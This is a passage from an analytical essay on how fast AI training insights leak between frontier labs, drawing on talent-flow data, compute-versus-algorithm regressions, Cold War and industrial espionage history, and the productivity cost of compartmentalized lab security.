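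*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ranks companies by their place in the whole network of job moves, using 535 million employment records from 2010 to 2022. It uses PageRank, which gives a company a high score if it attracts people from other high-scoring companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple ranked highest in the United States. When a company's score rose by one standard deviation, its market value plus debt, minus cash, was about 2.3 percent higher the next year, after controlling for the size of its AI workforce.

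AI hiring became much more concentrated between 2010 and 2022, as the tenth of companies that recruited the most went from hiring 56 percent of the AI workers who moved to hiring 73 percent. But in an average year, 27 percent of the most central American companies in the AI network lost that position, compared with under 10 percent in the network of other workers. So large recruiters were getting a growing share of the knowledge that moves with people, but none could be sure of staying at the center. Li and colleagues' data end before the release of ChatGPT had much effect on hiring, and they include banks, retailers and carmakers, whose AI staff mostly apply methods that others invented.

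### Moves between the frontier labs

The figures on moves among the frontier labs are more recent, though they come from commercial firms and only count people. Fortune (2025) described a report by the venture capital firm SignalFire, which found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. For moves between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the people it hired over the previous two years, while OpenAI had kept 67 percent.

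Over twelve months, a quarter of the researchers and senior engineers who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to figures from the data company Zeki that Fortune (2026) reported in August. DeepMind used to add about twelve such people for each one who left, but that had fallen to about two. Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was 22 to 1.

If people carry insights with them, Anthropic has gained far more from its rivals than it has lost to them. That fits its rise to the front of the industry, but researchers also prefer to join a lab that is already doing well. Zeki's researchers suggest that DeepMind's stricter publication rules made it less attractive to people who want to publish. If so, the rules caused some insights to leave with staff, though they were meant to prevent leaks through papers.

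Researchers can also trace these moves one company at a time. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) does this for the founding of xAI, Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab, with OpenAI at the center of the map. Such a map identifies people who could have carried knowledge, but it doesn't distinguish an engineer who ran OpenAI's data centers from one who designed its reasoning models.

### Separating compute, shared progress and secret methods

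Test scores let researchers study the models themselves. The largest such study is the one by Mertens and colleagues, who credited compute with 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance. They estimated each model's training compute by multiplying its number of weights by the number of tokens it trained on and by six. They then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

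Here y is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100 percent. Ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which would raise a score of 30 percent to 49 percent.

Mertens and colleagues measure shared progress by the period effect, which is the improvement at equal compute that all developers had in common by a given date. They divided October 2022 to March 2025 into three periods. Models in the last period scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models in the first with the same compute. Dividing 0.69 by 0.79, the log-odds gain from a tenfold increase in compute, gives 0.88, so shared progress multiplied effective compute by 10^0.88, or about 7.5.

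The study measures proprietary methods, or "secret sauce", by the developer effect, which is how much better one company's models do than those of small developers, given the same compute and date. The effect was a factor of 2.3 for DeepSeek and 60.5 for Microsoft. The remainder covers whatever compute, date and developer don't explain, such as a model's special training for one kind of task.

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores, developers explained 14 to 18 percent, and nearly half fell into the remainder. Compute matters far more at the frontier because the best models differ so much in size. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2 percent, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6 percent. By the study's estimates, GPT-4.5 used almost 5,000 times as much compute. This table shows how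 much each factor added to the log-odds:

| | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Remainder | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The score rose by less than compute alone would have raised it. Mertens and colleagues concluded that a developer is unlikely to keep a lead without more compute than its rivals.

Efficiency matters more for small models. In early 2023 the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15 percent was Google's Flan-UL2. By the end of the period it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which used a fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally to this saving. With small developers included, the compute needed for that score fell by a factor of almost 8,000. But such figures can leave out much of the compute used. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting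 down a model with 15 billion weights and retraining it on the original's outputs, and the estimate does not include training the original.

### What the regression can say about leaks

Mertens and colleagues inferred from the differences between developers that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. If every good method reached every developer within weeks, some should not be able to get dozens of times as much as others from the same compute.

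This is reasonable, but the regression can't show how fast insights spread. Suppose OpenAI finds a trick that doubles its efficiency. While only OpenAI has it, the trick raises OpenAI's developer effect or the remainder for its newest model. Once everyone uses it, it raises the period effect by the same amount whether rivals heard about it in conversation, read it in a paper or found it themselves. The study also gives each developer a single effect for the whole two and a half years, because it has too few models to estimate one for each period. An advantage that one company held throughout could therefore look the same as a larger one that it lost halfway through.

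A large developer effect can also come from a published method. Microsoft trained its best-known small models, the Phi series, partly on artificial textbook-style text, which is good preparation for a test like MMLU-Pro, and described that approach publicly. The estimates are too imprecise to use for the companies whose secrets matter most. The estimate for OpenAI is a factor of about 10, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2 to more than 500. The effects for Anthropic and xAI are just as uncertain.

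The estimate of shared progress also depends heavily on which models are included. It is 7.5-fold for all 809 models, about twofold for the 122 from major developers, and about 50-fold for the larger half of those 122. In the full sample, all of the progress came between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third.

The compute figures for frontier models are also unreliable. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Mertens and colleagues put its training compute at about 6×10^25 operations, which is what their formula gives if every token uses all the weights. The real figure is about 3×10^24, so V3 was around 18 times as efficient as it appears in the study. They relied on an outsider's guesses for 16 other models, including the secretive labs' best. When they left those models out, V3 became the best model of the last period.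 Compute was still the largest factor, at +1.5, but shared progress was almost half as large.

The guess for GPT-4.5's compute was 4×10^27 operations. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations, a fortieth of the guess for GPT-4.5. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), though a reply to the post pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Fable, to have used more. Either the guess for GPT-4.5 was much too high, or better methods and data have since replaced a great deal of compute.

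Mertens and colleagues also excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because their data did not cover the compute these models use while answering. When they included the models, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor. Their main result therefore leaves out the clearest recent case of an algorithmic insight that gave one developer a lead.

The pace of progress has also changed since their data end. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Anthropic published its own curve in December, though *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan,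 2026) notes that labs rarely share such data. A loss curve does not show how much of the improvement came from compute, data or methods. Outsiders also cannot place other labs' models on OpenAI's curve, because OpenAI measured it on text from its own codebase.

### Catching up with an older model

Some analysts estimate how fast the compute needed to match an older model falls. This catch-up rate is much higher than most estimates of progress in methods. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates it at 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The estimate uses, for each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. A line fitted to those models' compute over time gives the yearly fall. The falls ranged from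 twofold a year at one score to almost 30,000-fold at another, so the average is very rough.

A fast rate of catch-up doesn't show that insights leak quickly, because the rate would be high even if nothing leaked. Suppose a lab trains a model with 10^26 operations and a year later uses its own discoveries to train an equally good one with 5×10^24, a 20-fold catch-up within one company.

The first model to reach a given score may also have used more compute than necessary. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one of the scores in MIRI's data. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute, by outside estimates. Anthropic could not have learned from Grok 3 and trained a new model in a week. It already had more efficient methods, and xAI had made up for less efficient methods by using more chips.

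Distillation also helps developers catch up faster without passing on any methods. Reasoning models seem to need little compute by this measure because it counts only training compute, and part of their ability comes from the compute they use when answering.

A leader that wants to stay ahead cares more about frontier progress, the gain that better methods bring at the largest scale it can train at. Researchers have to extrapolate this gain from smaller experiments, because nobody trains last year's design with this year's compute just to compare them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests many of the changes behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In small models, those changes explained less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and data, both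 of which save more compute as models grow.

They also found that combining all the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over the older design, well below the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the savings from each change. A rival that steals several insights may therefore gain much less than their separate values suggest, especially if it already uses similar tricks.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of each year's public recipes and public datasets. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together, these gains come to about 1.9-fold a year, close to the rate implied by the cost of Karpathy's nanochat. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the gain from the core learning algorithm alone at about 30 percent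 a year since 2018.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | The core learning algorithm alone, since 2018 | 1.3-fold |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and public data in small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.9-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress that all developers share, 2022 to 2025 | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Efficiency across many benchmarks | 6-fold |
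| MIRI | Least compute that matches an older model, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The choice among these rates can reverse a judgment about who is keeping up. DeepSeek's V3 passed GPT-4 after 21 months with a seventh of the compute, which matches the industry's pace if the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year. If it falls 20-fold, a developer keeping pace would have needed only about 1/190 of GPT-4's compute, and DeepSeek would look far behind. Measuring how much had leaked would require knowing how much compute OpenAI itself would have needed in December 2024 to train a model as good as V3, and OpenAI has not published that.

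## How long rivals took in earlier strategic technologies

The record for AI covers only a few years, and outsiders rarely know when a rival learned a method. Historians know much more about the atomic bomb and the early cotton mill, partly because governments have since opened their files. In these older cases, the diffusion lag is the time a follower took to learn the secret plus the time it took to build the technology. The two could differ greatly. The Soviet Union had the design of the American plutonium bomb a month before the Americans first tested it, but needed four more years to explode a copy.

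### Six races between the superpowers

When Bostrom wrote that leaders in strategic technology are typically a few months to a few years ahead, he relied on six races between the United States and the Soviet Union. His dates hold up, but three of the gaps depend on what counts as success:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap | Gap by another measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4.1 years | |
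| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years | 9 months, to a Soviet bomb of 1953 that used some fusion |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months | |
| Human in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 1 month | 10 months, to the first American in orbit |
| Intercontinental missile in service | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | Soviet Union first by 15 months, counting full-range test flights |
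| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years | |

The shortest gaps are weak evidence about copying. The United States had announced in 1955 that it would launch a satellite, so its program was already well advanced when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Countries other than the two superpowers took far longer. China first sent a person into space in 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union.

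The hydrogen bomb shows how fast a rival can follow without a blueprint. The American design used a fission explosion to compress a separate stage of fusion fuel. That idea dates from 1951, a year after Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet Union's best atomic spy. Soviet physicists seem to have reached it themselves in 1954, and they tested it the next year. They caught up faster than they had with the fission bomb, for which they had stolen plans. By then they had reactors, trained staff and a working fission bomb.

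### What the spies delivered

Moscow received more than Fuchs's sketch and description. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports that David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, credits Fuchs with the key information on implosion, the method used to detonate it. A second Los Alamos physicist, Ted Hall, independently gave Soviet intelligence the same design. Others sent part of a bomb's trigger, 162 micrograms of uranium-235 and plans of the Oak Ridge uranium plant. The spies made up less than 0.1 percent of the Manhattan Project's workforce but delivered about 10,000 pages in all.

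Implosion was the most valuable secret because it let the Soviet Union use plutonium. A bomb explodes when enough fissile material is packed together. The simplest design fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, but separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium is slow, and the Western allies had bought up most of the world's high-grade ore. A reactor can make plutonium from ordinary uranium, but plutonium goes off too early in this design. An implosion bomb surrounds a ball of plutonium with explosives that squeeze it, and doubling its density cuts the amount needed to a quarter. With implosion, the West's hold on good ore mattered much less.

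Five days after the United States bombed Hiroshima, its government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the bomb project. The report left out the bomb's design but described the methods of producing fissile material. Soviet engineers used it as a primer and as a checklist of problems to solve.

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet program, had his scientists check the stolen data by calculation and experiment before relying on it. The data might have been American disinformation, and the program's leaders had reason to fear execution if the first test failed. Two spies supplied the same design, which reassured them. Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951, but Stalin's government wanted the first test to use the American design, which had already worked. Nuclear Weapon Archive describes the 1949 device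 as an exact copy, based on detailed documents that Russian intelligence released in the early 1990s.

### Why the bomb still took four years

Kurchatov had the design in June 1945 but almost no uranium and no reactor. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash program and told him he could have anything he asked for. According to a New York Review of Books review of Holloway's history, Kurchatov followed the American route, working on both plutonium and uranium-235. The uranium came from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and new mines in Central Asia, where prisoners dug it.

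Soviet troops had also found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany. According to the physicist Yulii Khariton, Kurchatov said this find alone had saved about a year. Even so, the first experimental reactor did not run until December 1946. A reactor large enough to make plutonium for weapons started in June 1948 and took about another year to produce enough for one bomb.

The United States ran its first reactor in December 1942 and tested a bomb 31 months later. The Soviet Union took 32 months to get from its first reactor to a bomb test, even though it had the bomb design from the start. Knowing how to build the bomb evidently did little to speed up this part of the work, because copying documents could not give the Soviets a stock of plutonium.

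Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952, more than seven years after the Americans, even though British scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos and gone home knowing a great deal about the bomb. The United States had stopped sharing nuclear secrets in 1946, and Britain did not decide to build a bomb until January 1947 and had far less money to spend on it.

### How much time the spying saved

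American officials expected their atomic monopoly to last longer than it did, an easy mistake for a leader that doesn't know what has leaked. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, largely because he believed it lacked uranium. In July 1949, a month before the Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that scientists, generals and politicians all failed to predict the date accurately.

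After the spying came to light, others estimated how much time it had saved the Soviet Union. Gordon Dean, chairman of the American Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY*. Dean thought only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb, and Fuchs had been one of those who knew everything. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that all the nuclear spies together saved about two years. Holloway judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spies, which implies that spying saved two to three years.

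In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), Gordin doubts that the spying saved any time, because checking the stolen data took so much work, though he grants that the spying "surely saved much uncertainty". Checking a design is normally much easier than inventing one, so some saving seems likely. But even Holloway's figure is a judgment about what would have happened without the spying.

The witnesses also had reasons to slant their accounts. The Nuclear Weapon Archive suggests that Russian intelligence released its files to repair a reputation ruined by the failed coup of 1991, and the physicists had as much reason to stress their own work. Holloway knew both sides. He told the Nuclear Museum that he had twice visited Sarov, the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos, and had met Khariton and Andrei Sakharov.

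If the spies saved one to three years, the lag would have been five to seven years without them, so a nearly complete leak shortened it by roughly a fifth to two fifths. The time saved may still have affected world politics. Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in the late 1940s but agreed in 1950, and some historians think his bomb was one reason he changed his mind.

The United States did not use its four-year nuclear monopoly to dominate the world, though Bostrom thinks it may have been able to. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, among others, suggested threatening war to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In a discussion of Bostrom's book that KatjaGrace hosted, one reader thought a quick American attack could have succeeded. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory and most of its factories to Germany in 1941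 and 1942. The United States had few bombs in the first years, which supports the second reader's view.

### Jet engines that China could take apart

A country could buy jet engines and still be unable to make them. The American F100, which powers the F-15 fighter, entered service in the 1970s. China began work on the WS-10, an engine of the same general class, in the 1980s. Its engineers could take apart the Western airliner engines it had bought and the Russian fighter engines it later received. But well into the 2010s, China was still buying Russian engines for many of its fighters.

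The hardest parts to copy are the turbine blades. The gas that hits them is hotter than the melting point of their alloy, so manufacturers cast each blade as a single metal crystal with internal passages for cooling air. An engineer can cut a blade open and measure the passages, but that doesn't show how to cool the mold so that one crystal grows instead of thousands, or how to do it reliably for every blade in the engine. China lacked the alloys, the casting skill and the years of testing needed to learn which blades crack. Such tacit knowledge and specialized factories take a long time to acquire, even with an example to study.

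Jet engines became harder to copy as the technology advanced. Britain sold the Soviet Union Rolls-Royce engines in 1946 and 1947, and within about two years Soviet factories were making copies for the MiG-15 fighter. Those early engines were easier to copy because they ran cooler than later ones and had solid blades.

A country can also own a technology without using it well. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) notes that the British Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but wanted its planes mainly to spot targets for battleships. Japan and the United States used carriers as moving airfields, which transformed naval warfare. Horowitz expects technology that only militaries develop to be harder to copy than technology with a commercial market. He thinks military AI will spread quickly if it resembles what companies sell,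 unless only the richest can afford the necessary computing power.

### Britain's ban on exporting machines

In the eighteenth century, Britain passed a series of laws that made it a crime for skilled workers to emigrate or for anyone to export textile machinery. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the last restrictions on machinery exports in 1843.

The laws were hard to enforce because a skilled worker could carry the design in his head. Samuel Slater had apprenticed in a mill that used the water-powered spinning machines Richard Arkwright patented in 1769. In 1789 he sailed for the United States without drawings or models, reportedly dressed as a farm worker. The Rhode Island merchant Moses Brown already owned copies of Arkwright's machines, but they did not work properly. Slater rebuilt them and was spinning cotton by the end of 1790. Two decades later the Boston merchant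 Francis Cabot Lowell toured British mills and memorized what he could of their power looms. With the help of a mechanic, Paul Moody, he had one running in Massachusetts by 1814.

Americans therefore waited about twenty years for someone who knew how the spinning machines worked, then took about one year to put that knowledge to use. The ban may well have lengthened the wait, but manufacturers might have been slow to adopt the machines anyway, because American labor was costly and the country had little industry to build on.

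Britain kept its lead after losing the secret. In the mid-nineteenth century, some sixty years after Slater's mill opened, it still had more than half of the world's cotton spindles. It had cheap coal, experienced machine builders and an enormous export trade, and its manufacturers kept improving the machines.

### How fast companies learn of one another's plans

In ordinary industries, the economist Edwin Mansfield measured how long companies took to learn about a rival's technology separately from how long they took to build it themselves. His 1985 paper, *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, used data from 100 American companies. Rivals generally knew of a company's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and generally knew in detail how the product or process worked within about a year.

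Building a rival product took longer than finding out about the original. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, measures imitation time from the start of the imitator's own research to the day its product goes on sale, which excludes the time spent finding out. Mansfield and two colleagues studied 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, imitators needed about 70 percent of the time and 65 percent of the money that the innovator had spent. Fourteen of the products had no imitator yet, so Mansfield used the innovators' own estimates for those.

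Suppose a company takes four years to develop a product that an average imitator could copy in 2.8 years. If the imitator learned of the decision to develop it after 15 months and started immediately, it would finish about two weeks after the innovator. Few companies would commit so early because of a rumor, and the 2.8 years and 15 months are based on averages from different studies. But the example shows how a rival can copy an idea and still release its product soon after the leader.

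Individual products varied widely around these averages. According to Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, copying about half of the products cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent as much as the original innovation. For one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had specialized know-how that its patents did not reveal. Competitors imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years, and a patent typically raised the cost of copying by only 11 percent. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the innovator would have had to disclose its secrets.

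Companies were more protective of processes than of products, because it is hard to tell whether a foreign rival is illegally using a process. In Mansfield's sample of chemical companies, managers expected to exploit 72 percent of research projects on entirely new products through foreign subsidiaries, compared with 17 percent of projects on entirely new processes. They planned to use the rest of the new processes at home and export the output.

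A head start can protect a company even after its methods are known. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed research managers across American industry, who generally rated being first and gaining production experience as better protection than patents. Mansfield found that it took more than ten years before all the major companies in coal, steel, railroads and brewing were using important new techniques, even though these were not secret. The companies often had working equipment and were in no hurry to scrap it. Late starters then replaced their old methods faster than the pioneers had.

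Some followers copy much better than others. In the 1980s Japanese companies developed new products faster and more cheaply than American ones, but Mansfield found in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* that they had this advantage only when they built on technology from outside the company.

### Which delay applies to AI

| Case | Time to learn the method | Time to put it to use |
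|---|---|---|
| Soviet fission bomb | None; the design arrived before the first American test | 4 years |
| Chinese fighter engines | Little for the basic design | More than 20 years |
| American cotton spinning | About 20 years | About 1 year |
| Average new industrial product | About 1 year | 70 percent of the innovator's own time |
| Public-key encryption | 2 to 4 years | Very little |

Bostrom suggested that mathematical inventions may resemble AI more than bombs do, because they need no new physical infrastructure. One such invention is public-key encryption, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had found one of its two best-known methods by 1973 and the other by 1974. GCHQ kept this secret until 1997, but outside researchers found the methods in 1976 and 1977, two to four years after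 GCHQ and without any known leak. Soon anyone with a computer could use them.

If a rival can run a new AI method on chips it already owns, it has almost nothing to build, so the method resembles encryption far more than the atomic bomb. The lag is then roughly the time the rival needs to learn the method, plus the weeks or months needed to test it and train a model. A rival without the chips is closer to Kurchatov's position in 1945, when he had the bomb's design but had to wait for the fissile material.

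The Soviet delay in building the bomb came from mining uranium and making plutonium, so it is little evidence of how long a leader could stay ahead of a rival with as many chips. This weakens Kokotajlo's use of the Soviet bomb as evidence that a leader can stay ahead despite spies.

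## What secrecy inside a lab costs in research speed

A rival with enough chips can use a leaked AI method within months, so a developer that wants to stay ahead has to keep its methods secret. The surest way is to let few of its own staff know them. But researchers build on one another's work, so a lab that hides its methods from its own researchers may improve those methods more slowly.

Compartmentalization means giving each person in an organization only the knowledge they need. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of leaking any given secret they know. If all of them know a secret, the chance that someone leaks it that year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent. If only 30 know it, the chance is 3 percent. Compartmentalization also limits how much one person can leak, because someone who works only on data can't reveal how the company trains its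 models.

### One question at five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for insights, one for each strength of attacker that their experts rated. They illustrate the levels with an invented company whose training team has found a recipe that saves hundreds of millions of dollars in compute. Dr. Chen, a researcher on the data team, is deciding which data to work on next, so she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data mix.

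If the company has no security, Dr. Chen asks in a chat channel, and a colleague pastes the whole recipe there, where dozens of people can read it. At Level 1, the company encrypts its messages and checks logins properly, but any employee can still open the recipe.

At Level 2, only the training team and people with a clear need can open it. Dr. Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how the results vary with the data. This arrangement depends more on managers' judgment than on software.

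At Level 3 each team's work becomes a formal compartment, with a meaningless code name and its own nondisclosure agreement. When a team that has never exchanged anything with the training team asks it for information, the owner of the training compartment has to approve the request. One of the training researchers then writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. Software logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between the two teams.

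At Level 4, two people have to approve the request. The company marks the summary so that it can trace a leaked copy to Dr. Chen, and her computer restricts any document she writes from it. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a hacker who controls all of the data team's servers can't read the training team's files.

At Level 5 the two teams work in separate sealed facilities, and Dr. Chen doesn't know who is on the training team. Her question goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it on a storage device to a handover point.

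Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't say how long each answer takes. A chat reply might take ten minutes and a Level 5 reply a week. The first answer will often raise a second question, and at Level 5 that question has to go through the same channel.

The summary may also leave out something Dr. Chen needed, because its writer has to guess which details matter to a team whose work they can't see. The scientists who helped others build the TEA laser often guessed wrong, even when they wanted to help. Gundlach and colleagues found that the savings from training methods overlap, so a team that can't see the others' work may spend months on a trick that adds almost nothing.

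### Where the work slows

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little loss at the first two levels, which mostly consist of good practice that many AI developers may already follow. The rules then become much more intrusive:

| Level | Examples of new rules for staff | Expected effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary cybersecurity | Minimal |
| 2 | Share sensitive research only with teams that need it | Minimal |
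| 3 | No personal devices or removable storage for AI research; monitoring for unusual behavior | Noticeable limits on flexibility |
| 4 | No wireless internet in secure buildings; limits on foreign travel; reporting of personal relationships; searches on leaving | Likely to reshape how the organization works |
| 5 | One compartment per person; no remote work; security clearances; possibly living on site | Likely to reshape how the organization works, with no exceptions even when systems fail |

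They think security conflicts with productivity more sharply for insights than for model weights, because protecting weights mostly means guarding a few servers, while protecting insights means restricting how people work every day. They consider the Level 5 rule that keeps each person in one compartment especially hard for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Level 5 also limits the most sensitive insights to people cleared by one country's government or vetted in a similar way. Many researchers at American labs are foreign citizens, so a lab might lose more from this rule than from all the slow approvals.

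The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether the strictest security measures are worth it. Some who had worked in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the need for soundproofed or shielded rooms, while those from the intelligence world mostly considered them essential against a foreign state. Experts who disagreed about measures that would hurt productivity generally accepted both that the loss would be large and that security was needed. They differed over whether a particular company's insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

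### What the labs do now

Anthropic adopted need-to-know rules early. In August 2023, when it had about 150 employees, Dario Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the company had spent the previous few months limiting who knew about each of its "compute multipliers", its name for design changes that make training more efficient. Very few people could leak all of them, though more could leak one. Amodei compared this to how intelligence agencies and resistance cells work. If everyone at a company of 1,000 people knows every secret, he said, "I guarantee you have a leaker", and a spy as well.

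OpenAI has gone further, at least for some projects. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that the company uses "tenting", under which only people admitted to a project may see its code and data or discuss it. OpenAI did this for o1, code-named Strawberry, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* adds that people working on o1 could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI had also introduced fingerprint scans and disconnected some systems from outside networks. These are Level 4 measures in RAND's scheme, though the reports don't suggest that OpenAI met the rest of that level.

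According to SiliconANGLE, tenting made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", but said OpenAI had since learned to give people access to the parts they needed. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* says the system walls off even senior staff from one another. These accounts appear to come from the same Financial Times report and its few unnamed sources, and none includes an estimate of how much time OpenAI lost.

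Whatever tenting cost, it could not hide what customers learned from using o1, which DeepSeek nearly matched four months after the preview.

Other labs may have been less strict. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that the labs had almost no background checks and hardly any barriers between projects, and that anyone could look in through their office windows. This conflicts with the account Amodei gave ten months earlier, but Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI and may have known less about Anthropic.

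No one has published a measurement of how much compartmentalization slows an AI lab. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give no figure, and Aschenbrenner's 10 percent slowdown was only an example. OpenAI and Anthropic have both improved their models quickly under their secrecy rules, so the rules can't have slowed them severely. But their compute has also grown, and outsiders don't know how fast they would have moved without the rules. A lab could learn more by putting similar teams under different rules and comparing their output, though it would have little reason to publish the result.

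Deliberate delays are easier to measure. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to develop new protections, and that Amodei might extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January. A lab slowed by 15 percent would lose about six weeks over nine months.

### Groves and the scientists at Los Alamos

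The Manhattan Project faced the same choice under much stricter security than any AI lab has. General Groves wanted Los Alamos to be a military laboratory with its scientists in uniform. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, was willing, but many of the scientists he was trying to recruit were not, and Groves gave way. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Oppenheimer insisted on free discussion inside the laboratory and in return accepted tight controls on outside contact.

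By June 1943, Oppenheimer let written material at Los Alamos go to anyone who could work more effectively with it. He didn't restrict conversation, but he urged people to think before they spoke. The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium on its technical work. Groves complained that it covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer answered that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians.

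Groves kept the barriers between sites. He forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from the project's Chicago laboratory and Oak Ridge plants, although the Department of Energy considers this information to have been vital to Los Alamos. The bomb's designers needed to know when uranium and plutonium would arrive, and how much, to plan their work.

Groves had reasons for this secrecy. Goldberg (1995) writes in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves understood the scientists' work was only one of many critical parts of the project. A worker watching dials at Oak Ridge could do the job well without knowing how a bomb worked. In an AI company, too, the staff who keep the data center running may not need the training recipe, but the people who design the next model probably need to know most of what their colleagues learned from the last one.

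Some evidence suggests that barriers between researchers slowed work on the atomic bomb. Before Los Alamos opened, scientists at several universities divided the early design work. David Hawkins, who wrote the laboratory's history in 1946, judged that even the first nuclear calculations had been "seriously hampered" because the work was not in one place, according to Los Alamos Science (1983). Part of that trouble came from distance rather than secrecy.

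The physicist Richard Feynman recalled a more direct case from Los Alamos, where young soldiers ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for and took nine months to solve three problems. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to tell them about the bomb, and the group solved nine problems in the next three months. Feynman had also found ways to run several problems at once, so the soldiers' new knowledge explains only part of the ninefold gain.

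Los Alamos could allow free discussion among its staff because it cut them off from everyone else. Officials read personal mail, and until the fall of 1944 residents could leave the area only in emergencies. AI researchers in San Francisco go home every evening and meet friends from rival companies, so a lab there has to rely more on barriers between its own teams.

Even this isolation failed to keep the bomb secret, because Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall were both inside it. Stricter compartments might have stopped Fuchs from learning so much about the rest of the project, but they would probably not have protected the most valuable secret, the implosion design, because both men worked on implosion.

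### Secret patents in the Second World War

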